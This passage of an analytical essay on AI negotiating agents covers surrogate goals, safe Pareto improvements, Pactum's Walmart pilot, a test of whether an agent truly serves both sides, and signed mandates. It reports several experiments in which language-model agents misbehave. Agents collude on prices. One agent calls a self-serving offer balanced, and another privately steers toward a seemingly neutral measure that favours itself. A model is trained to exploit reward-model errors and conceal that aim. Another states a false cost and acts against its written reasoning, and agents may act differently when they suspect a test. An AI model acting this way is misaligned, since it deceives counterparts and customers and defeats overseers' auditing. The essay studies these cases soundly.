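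*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial version. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the local market. If the business's agent objects just as strongly to the rival burning $100, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out either threat would cost the rival $100, but burning the money would not harm the business.

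Researchers tried to give language-model agents a surrogate goal and tested them on 101 threat scenarios. An agent succeeded if it gave in to a threat to burn money as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. Training the model on examples or using a three-step procedure worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. In the procedure, the model first detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally decides how to respond without seeing any mention of surrogate goals, because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in.

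The procedure also had few side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The tests used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a prompt might work better today. They also included no live threatener, so they don't show whether a real one would switch to the harmless threat.

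### Aliceland and Bobbesia

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a term from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' instructions in a way that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played under the original instructions.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. A country with an army can invade one without, gaining 5 while the other loses 5. Bringing an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both representatives bring one. If both then demand the desert, there is a devastating war.

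The parliaments agree to change their representatives' instructions. Neither representative may bring an army, and each must score conflicting demands as if they had led to war, even though they do no damage without armies. In the table, Aliceland's number comes first.

| Choices | Result with armies | Result without armies | Representatives' new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
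| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new scores match the old results exactly, so the representatives face the same strategic problem and should make the same choices. The countries get what they would have got anyway if the representatives would have avoided war, and each gets 1 instead of −3 if they would have gone to war.

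The false score is essential because if the representatives scored a clash at its real value of 1, demanding would always be their best choice, and both countries would get 1. Under the old instructions, Bobbesia might have backed down, leaving Aliceland with 2, so Aliceland could reasonably refuse the change.

A plain compromise, such as tossing a coin for the prize, can fail for a similar reason. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, observe that if each side expects the other to give way, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Either side may also pretend to expect this in order to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the two sides to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

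Oesterheld and Conitzer deliberately avoid assigning probabilities to the representatives' choices, but the benefit can be calculated for a specific case. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. Under the old instructions, war then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1.

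The manufacturer and the supplier could treat deadlock the same way. Suppose each agent independently decides to insist on 60 one time in five. The principals agree to sign an equal split whenever both agents insist, but the agents still score that result as no deal. If the agents behave as before, each principal's average rises from 48 to 50.

### Whether the other side believes it

These arrangements depend on each side trusting the other's instructions. If Aliceland leaves its army at home and Bobbesia doesn't, Aliceland loses 5. Each parliament therefore makes its new instruction conditional on the other parliament giving the same one, and needs some way to check that it has. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards. Signed mandates could also serve as proof.

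Another problem with surrogate goals is that once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide this from Bob, since telling him invites threats against it. She also has a reason to delete the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, making the agent value keeping its new goals, or building an AI system with the surrogate goal from the start. If Bob doesn't believe Alice, he threatens her life as he would have anyway, so the attempt needn't leave her worse off.

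Even if the instructions are trustworthy, the agents may not treat an imaginary war like a real one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, whose choices can change with the order and wording of the options. A human representative who knows that nobody will die might also demand the desert more often.

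### How the counterpart responds

A rival doesn't have to choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent minds burned money and hostile advertisements equally, the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. The agent's owner could make it slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if the rival never notices the surrogate goal, the agent would then respond to ordinary threats differently from how its owner intended.

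The rival could also threaten both death and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal under which larger spheres are worse, so that a rival who wants more pressure threatens a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Alice's new goal could also attract more threats than she faced before, because death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres aren't. But if spheres were very expensive, Bob might lose his leverage and punish her for adopting the goal. Baumann therefore wants threats against the surrogate to be exactly as attractive as threats against the original, which is hard to arrange when mining technology can change the price of platinum. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

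Principals may also respond to the arrangement. If deadlock now leads to an equal split, a manufacturer has less to lose from deadlock and may choose a more stubborn agent for the next round of talks. The guarantee holds only if the agents bargain as they would have without the arrangement.

### Which improvement to choose

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of their example in which a clash without armies can end with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Aliceland prefers that arrangement and Bobbesia prefers the original one, so they have to bargain over which to adopt.

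Oesterheld and Conitzer admit the difficulty but reply that a country can accept whichever improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia would still avoid the war. This is a good reply for a country that mainly fears war, but it lets the other side decide who gets most of the benefit.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied how often the problem arises in 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size. Safe Pareto improvements became much more common and more valuable when the players could commit to paying each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let the players shift the benefits from one to the other.

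### A fair agent for selfish reasons

A selfish principal may install an agent that isn't selfish. Suppose the manufacturer's agent will neither propose nor accept a division of the 100 points that gives either side less than 40. Everyone can see this rule, and all the other negotiators will accept any share above 0.

| Manufacturer's agent | Gain when the other side proposes | Gain when it proposes |
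|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 | 99 |
| Fair | 40 | 60 |

A manufacturer gets 39 more points with a fair agent when the other side proposes, and 39 fewer when its own agent proposes. A manufacturer that cares only about its own gain should therefore choose the fair agent if the other side proposes in more than half of its negotiations.

A principal would do better still with an agent that insisted on fairness only when the other side proposed. Whether this works depends on what the agent's counterparts can check. If they judge the agent by its whole record, it may have to make generous offers itself before they believe it will reject unfair ones.

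Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a related case in which only one side changes its agent. Two robots share a resource, and the first robot's owner always benefits if it steals more than its share. The second robot therefore guards the resource closely, which slows both robots down. If the first owner commits its robot not to steal, the second robot can stop guarding and both owners gain. The first robot then does not steal, although its owner would have preferred that it steal if the second robot had not been guarding the resource.

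The fair agent's objective is joint in the same sense. When it proposes, it gives the supplier 40 points that the supplier would not have insisted on, and it would do so even if fairness were no longer advantageous. By contrast, Therapist 2.0 in the MIT competition was considerate only as a tactic.

So an agent may sincerely pursue fairness, at least in the sense that fairness best predicts its choices, because a self-interested principal gained by giving it that objective. The principal's motive doesn't make the agent's objective one-sided, just as a shop assistant can be honest even if the owner hired her because honesty brings customers back. If a system's goal is whatever its designers built it to achieve, the agent arguably also has the goal of making money for the manufacturer.

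The motive matters more for how long the manufacturer will keep using a fair agent. If the manufacturer starts making most of the proposals, the fair agent will cost it money, and it will have a strong reason to replace the agent. A supplier that relies on the agent's fairness therefore also needs to know whether the manufacturer can change the agent's instructions.

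## How to tell whether a claim to serve both parties is true

A supplier that relies on an agent's fairness usually has only the vendor's assurance, and vendors have to appeal to both sides. When Walmart was about to try Pactum's negotiating software on some of its small suppliers, Chain Store Age quoted Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, as saying that if one party wins, "the other party will win as well." But Pactum promises buyers on its product page that its software "moves each supplier toward your payment terms". Pactum calculates that paying 10 days later on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million for the buyer, which suppliers provide by waiting 10 days longer to be paid.

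### What Walmart asked for and what suppliers said

Walmart tried the software in Canada in early 2021. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations*, the three-month pilot covered 89 suppliers of goods such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and was willing to make concessions on its standard right to end a contract. It also let the chatbot offer suppliers a chance to sell more in return for lower prices. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) adds that Walmart extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

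The suppliers seem to have liked it. The Program on Negotiation reports that 83 percent of those that closed deals spoke favourably of the process, especially being able to negotiate at their own pace. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 83 percent liked being able to make a counteroffer, which may be the same result described differently. Pactum claims that 82 percent of suppliers in a Walmart campaign on payment terms preferred its software to a human negotiator, while Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives the figure as roughly 75 percent.

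These figures are weak evidence of how well the suppliers did. The 83 percent who responded favourably were a share of only the suppliers that signed, so they amount to at most 53 percent of those in the pilot. Walmart had previously given many small suppliers a standard contract, so they may have been comparing the chatbot with no negotiation. A supplier can also enjoy the format and still get a poor price. The published accounts put a monetary value on Walmart's benefit but report only opinions from the suppliers.

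### Three readings of Rand's claim

Suppose the manufacturer buys €1 million of pallets a year from one supplier and pays after 30 days. An illustration on Pactum's page shows a supplier moving from 30 days to 75 in return for invitations to bid for future work. If the pallet supplier agreed to the same change, the manufacturer would hold about €123,000 that the supplier would otherwise have had. If the supplier borrows at 10 percent and the manufacturer at 5 percent, the change costs the supplier about €12,300 a year and saves the manufacturer about €6,200. The supplier gains only if the invitations bring in more than €12,300 a year in extra profit.

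Rand could mean only that nobody signs a deal that is worse for them than no deal. This is usually true, but it is a low standard, especially when the parties are renegotiating an existing contract. Suppose that refusing would cost the supplier the manufacturer's business, which brings in €50,000 of profit a year. If the supplier signs and the invitations prove worthless, it still makes €37,700, which is better than losing the business but €12,300 less than it made last year. None of the accounts of Walmart's pilot describes such a threat, though a small supplier might fear one anyway.

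He could also mean that negotiating over several terms at once lets both sides gain, which is Pactum's own defence of its method. The argument is sound. In the pallet example, paying the supplier 20 days sooner would save it about €5,500 a year and cost the manufacturer about €2,700. If the supplier cut its price by €4,000 a year in return, both sides would be more than €1,200 better off. Pactum's software negotiates early-payment discounts of this kind. The page's own example is less convincing, because the supplier accepts longer payment terms "in exchange for a better discount", and longer terms and a bigger discount would normally both favour the buyer.

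Pactum has the buyer set the request and the limits, and Kahn describes software that maximises value for the large corporation while trying to keep the vendor satisfied. This suggests that the software does not count the supplier's gain for its own sake, as the most ambitious reading of the claim would require. An agent with the objective Kahn describes would propose earlier payment when that lowers the price enough. It would also propose 75-day payment terms to any supplier willing to sign, even when the delay costs the supplier twice what it saves the buyer. An agent that maximised the total gain would propose the longer terms only if something else in the deal made up the difference.

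Rand's claim is therefore true of many individual trades but not of the software's objective. It also can't be true of every improvement for the buyer. If the manufacturer gets A instead of B, for example, it gains 15 points and the supplier loses 25.

### The sacrifice test

A tester can check for a joint objective by giving the agent a chance to help the supplier with no benefit to its principal. Suppose the supplier has already agreed to A, the two sides will never deal again, and nobody else will hear about the contract. The agent can still replace A with B, which the supplier would also sign. The manufacturer's gain would fall from 90 to 75, and the supplier's would rise from 5 to 30. An agent that maximises the total gain would switch to B, while a one-sided agent would keep A.

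The supplier's agreement to A matters to the test because, without it, a one-sided agent might offer B in case the supplier rejected A. The absence of later dealings matters too, because a one-sided agent might otherwise give up 15 points now to keep a supplier that will be useful next year.

The test also shows roughly how much weight the agent gives the supplier's gain. An agent with weight $k$ moves only if $k$ is above the buyer's loss divided by the supplier's gain, which is 0.6 for B. The tester can detect smaller weights by offering deals in which the buyer loses less for the same supplier gain.

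| Alternative to A (buyer's gain, supplier's gain) | Buyer gives up | Supplier gains | Agent moves if $k$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (75, 30) | 15 | 25 | 0.6 |
| 85, 30 | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 89, 30 | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 75, 4 | 15 | −1 | Never |

The last row guards against a false positive, since a language-model agent may move to B out of a habit of compromise, without considering what the supplier gets. If it also moves when the change would hurt both sides, it wasn't making a sacrifice for the supplier. An agent may also fail the test because it can't estimate the supplier's gains, so the tester should show it both columns.

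Agents can also behave differently when they suspect a test, so it helps to hide these choices among ordinary negotiations. Passing the test doesn't show why the agent has a joint objective. A manufacturer might have installed it for selfish reasons or written it into the prompt. In Project Swap, for instance, NDTV Profit reports that cooperative agents sometimes accepted books they liked less so that everyone would get one.

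Real negotiations sometimes come close to this test. Pactum keeps a record of every offer, counteroffer and decision. In another illustration on its page, the agent asks for a 2 percent discount, the supplier offers 1.5 percent, and the agent accepts because 1.5 percent is within the buyer's range. Accepting was less generous than it looks, because the supplier hadn't agreed to a larger discount and the agent gave up only the chance of one. An auditor could search the records for suppliers that opened with 3 percent when the agent had planned to ask for 2. If the agent handed back the extra percentage point without expecting to benefit from the supplier's goodwill later, that would be a real sacrifice.

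A buyer might well be unhappy with an agent that passed the test. The manufacturer got 75 points when it could have had 90, and unless it had authorised the agent to be generous, it would have good reason to complain. So when a supplier would sign A, a vendor can't keep both a promise to get the buyer the best possible deal and a promise to count the supplier's gain for its own sake.

### Friendliness, satisfaction and balance

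Friendly messages are easier to observe than sacrifices, but an agent can send them without giving anything up. An agent that keeps A can still congratulate the supplier, ask about its family and thank it for a pleasant conversation. Therapist 2.0, from the MIT competition, used this kind of warmth to claim more value.

A satisfied counterpart is slightly better evidence, because an agent that lied or bullied would probably leave some suppliers angry. But suppliers judge a deal without seeing the alternatives. A supplier that expected nothing and got 5 points from A may be delighted, even though the manufacturer would also have signed B, C or D. Participants in Project Deal gave almost the same fairness ratings to deals made by the stronger and weaker models, even though the two models got different prices.

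Balanced deals are a tempting sign of a joint objective because they can be measured. However, two one-sided agents that follow Zeuthen's rule also reach a balanced deal, and recent experiments show that how balanced a deal is can depend heavily on the circumstances. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of language-model agents bargain over the price of one item. They instructed every agent to maximise its own gain, then varied how many messages the agents could exchange and what they knew about each other. They scored each deal as

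$$\frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

where $v$ is the item's value to the buyer, $c$ is its cost to the seller and $p$ is the price. An equal split of the gain scores 1, and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0.

When GPT-6 Sol agents knew both $v$ and $c$ but could exchange only two messages, their deals scored an average of 0.06. A single deal with that score would split the gain about 98 to 2. With six messages, the average rose to 0.83, the score of a deal that splits the gain about 71 to 29. The agents had the same objective in both cases. With two messages, the agent that received the offer could only accept or reject it, so the first agent could demand nearly all of the gain.

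Grok 4.7's deals moved in the opposite direction when its agents learned more. With six messages, the average score fell from 0.89 when the agents knew only that a profitable price existed to 0.17 when they knew both numbers. In the second case, sellers got 98.7 percent of the gain when they spoke first and 17.4 percent when they spoke second. These average to about 58 percent, which would make the agent look fairly even-handed, although most of the deals were lopsided. A tester should therefore check which side had the advantage in each deal.

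### Sellers that stopped competing

Cooperation is also weak evidence of a joint objective. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's objective was to maximise its own profit. When the agents were given a private channel, they began coordinating almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

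An agent can profit from keeping a price agreement with its rivals even if it doesn't care about them. Suppose four sellers pay €10 per item and agree to charge €15. They split 100 customers equally, and each customer buys one item per round, so each seller earns €125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to €14.99 gets every customer and earns €499 that round, but if the others respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if it lasts at least four rounds.

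The sacrifice test would work here too. Suppose one seller learns that the next round is the last, but the others don't. If it keeps its price at €15, it gives up €374 it could have taken from its rivals. A seller that undercuts its rivals in that round was cooperating only while cooperation was profitable.

Anthropic also removed the agents' direct channels and found that they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. This may be tacit coordination, as Anthropic concludes, but economists would also expect sellers in a price war to match prices. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices stayed above the wholesale price, which is the important evidence. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, so they might settle on one price without any strategy.

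Even an agent that serves both parties perfectly may harm someone else. In the experiment, the sellers all did better from the agreement, and their customers did worse. A manufacturer and a supplier could similarly sign a contract that is good for both of them and bad for whoever buys the manufacturer's products.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Asking the agent what it wants is the easiest check but an unreliable one, because an agent's statements about fairness are moves in the negotiation. In another experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, two GPT-5.1 agents negotiated an exchange of resources. One described its counteroffer as "more balanced", although the offer raised its own share of the gain from 26.7 to 93.3 percent. The other agent objected, and they eventually reached a more balanced deal. Erdogan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration and don't report how common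 such claims are.

A procedure that sounds fair can also favour one side. In a separate test, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The agent assigned Rust privately reasoned that Rust would probably win, and that its proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other agents gave way when they lost. A negotiating agent could similarly propose whichever fairness rule leads to the contract its principal prefers.

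An agent may also deny an objective that it has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known errors. They then trained it not to admit this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim investigated the model. Three of them had access to the model's internals and its training data, and they found the aim. The fourth could only interact with the model from outside, and failed.

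The experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that a model's denial of a hidden aim is poor evidence, and that skilled investigators can do better with the right access. It doesn't show that commercial negotiators have secret aims, because the researchers planted this one. A supplier is in much the same position as the fourth team, but has less time and must decide whether to sign a contract.

Reading an agent's private reasoning helps, as the Rust example shows, but an agent can act against that reasoning. Erdogan and colleagues found 13 negotiations in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of them, its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer, so an observer who read only the explanation would have predicted the wrong action.

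The written instructions are better evidence of what the principal asked for. In the prompt for the resource exchange, Erdogan and colleagues told each agent that the counterpart's gain mattered "only for predicting acceptance". Anyone who read that sentence would know that the agent had not been instructed to seek balance for its own sake. Similarly, a supplier that could read the manufacturer's prompt would learn whether it mentioned suppliers' interests.

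However, a negotiating agent's prompt shows only part of its specified objective. The manufacturer's prompt might ask for the best outcome for both sides, while a separate program rejects any contract that gives the manufacturer less than 80 points. The agent could then sign only A. Habits from training can also override the prompt. The sacrifice test measures the agent's effective objective, including the influence of such programs and habits.

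### An advocate, a mediator and an honest advocate

Much of the confusion about serving both parties comes from mixing up three roles. An advocate tries to get the most for its principal. A mediator helps both sides without representing either. An honest advocate still works for one side but doesn't deceive the other.

| | Advocate with no duty of honesty | Honest advocate | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
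| Whose gain it seeks | Its principal's | Its principal's | Both sides' |
| Contract it prefers if both sides would sign any of the five | A | A | B, C or D, depending on its rule |
| Can it keep the buyer's €11 limit secret? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the buyer told it in confidence |
| Can it invent a rival quote of €10? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it truthfully claim to want the best deal for both sides? | No | No | Yes |

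The honest advocate fails the sacrifice test, but a supplier can still believe what the advocate says about rival quotes and delivery dates. Many suppliers would value that honesty more than a vague promise of fairness.

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator on 30 of their resource exchanges. The mediator, a third copy of the model, proposed a trade to maximise the total gain, and each side privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, the results were close to the best possible. When the agents negotiated directly, knowing each other's exact values lowered the total gain for all four models tested, compared with knowing only how the other side ranked the resources. A mediator can therefore make good use of information that self-interested negotiators would use against each other. With less information, direct negotiation worked better than the mediator,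 because the agents could learn about each other by talking.

A mediator that maximises the total would propose B, the manufacturer's second choice after A, so the supplier might reasonably ask who chose the mediator's rule.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that an agent must not act for the opposing party in the same transaction unless its principal consents. An agent that represents both sides must tell each of them and deal fairly with both. By this standard, Pactum's software is the buyer's agent, and a friendly conversation with a supplier doesn't make it the supplier's agent too.

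The claim is harder to judge when one company's model represents both sides in separate conversations, as Claude did in Project Deal. Each copy had its own principal and instructions, so the arrangement resembles two lawyers from the same firm more than one lawyer with two clients. The American Bar Association's rules generally treat lawyers in the same firm as sharing a conflict of interest, partly because they may share information and financial interests. Whether two copies of a model raise the same concern depends on what information the vendor lets them share and how the vendor makes money.

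Under the bar association's Rule 4.1, a lawyer representing a client must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to someone else, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the opponent. According to the official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or a party's statements about what it would settle for, as statements of material fact. So a lawyer would probably break the rule by inventing a rival quote of €10, but probably not by saying that her client "won't go above €10" when the client would pay €11.

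Anthropic sets a stricter standard in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave. It wants Claude to basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies or technically true statements meant to mislead. When Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. An honest advocate of this kind could refuse to disclose the €11 limit, but it shouldn't claim that the limit is €10.

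A developer's rule is evidence of how the developer wants its model to behave, but the model may not follow it. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 told a buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its cost was 22.4 and it acknowledged the profit in its private explanation. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish an intention to deceive. Still, it shows that a supplier can't infer from the constitution alone that the model is being honest.

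### What a signed mandate could prove

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how the agent could judge other agents' reliability without becoming too suspicious. The company declined to comment.

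One idea was a signed document that sets out what the agent is supposed to do, which Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares to a power of attorney. The accounts differ on who the document is for. IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则* describes a document in which users confirm the assignment and the rules to their own agent. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te* suggests that agents could use such documents to check each other's mandates, though this may be TecnoAndroid's own interpretation. A document that only the agent reads could help it follow its principal's wishes, but a supplier would learn nothing from it.

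If the supplier can read the mandate, a digital signature can show that the manufacturer approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. This would settle some questions, such as whether the agent has authority to sign a contract for 500 pallets. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that the European Union's digital identity wallets could carry similar proof of an agent's spending cap, the actions it may take and how long its authority lasts.

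A mandate could also support a claim about the agent's objective. If it instructs the agent to maximise the two sides' total gain, the manufacturer has committed itself in writing, and a supplier might have a legal complaint if the manufacturer had given the agent different instructions. But the signature can't prove that no other instructions exist, that the agent understands the mandate, or that the agent will follow it, so an agent with a genuine mandate to be fair could still sign A.

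The mandate can also reveal too much. If it includes the manufacturer's limit of €11, the supplier will ask for a price close to €11. The manufacturer could hide the limit and let the supplier check only whether a particular price is within the agent's authority, but a supplier that can check as often as it likes will soon find the limit. If it knows that the limit is between €9 and €11, it can ask about €10, then €9.50 or €10.50, halving the range each time. After eight questions, it knows the limit to the cent. A safer system would confirm the agent's authority only after the agent had made a binding offer.

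According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers think AI agents themselves may need certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. They compare this to the rules for American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. These requirements would mainly protect the agent's client. A certificate meant for suppliers would have to report different results, such as how often the agent made false statements and whether it moved from A to B in a sacrifice test. It would also have to identify the model version and instructions used in the test, because changing either could change the results.
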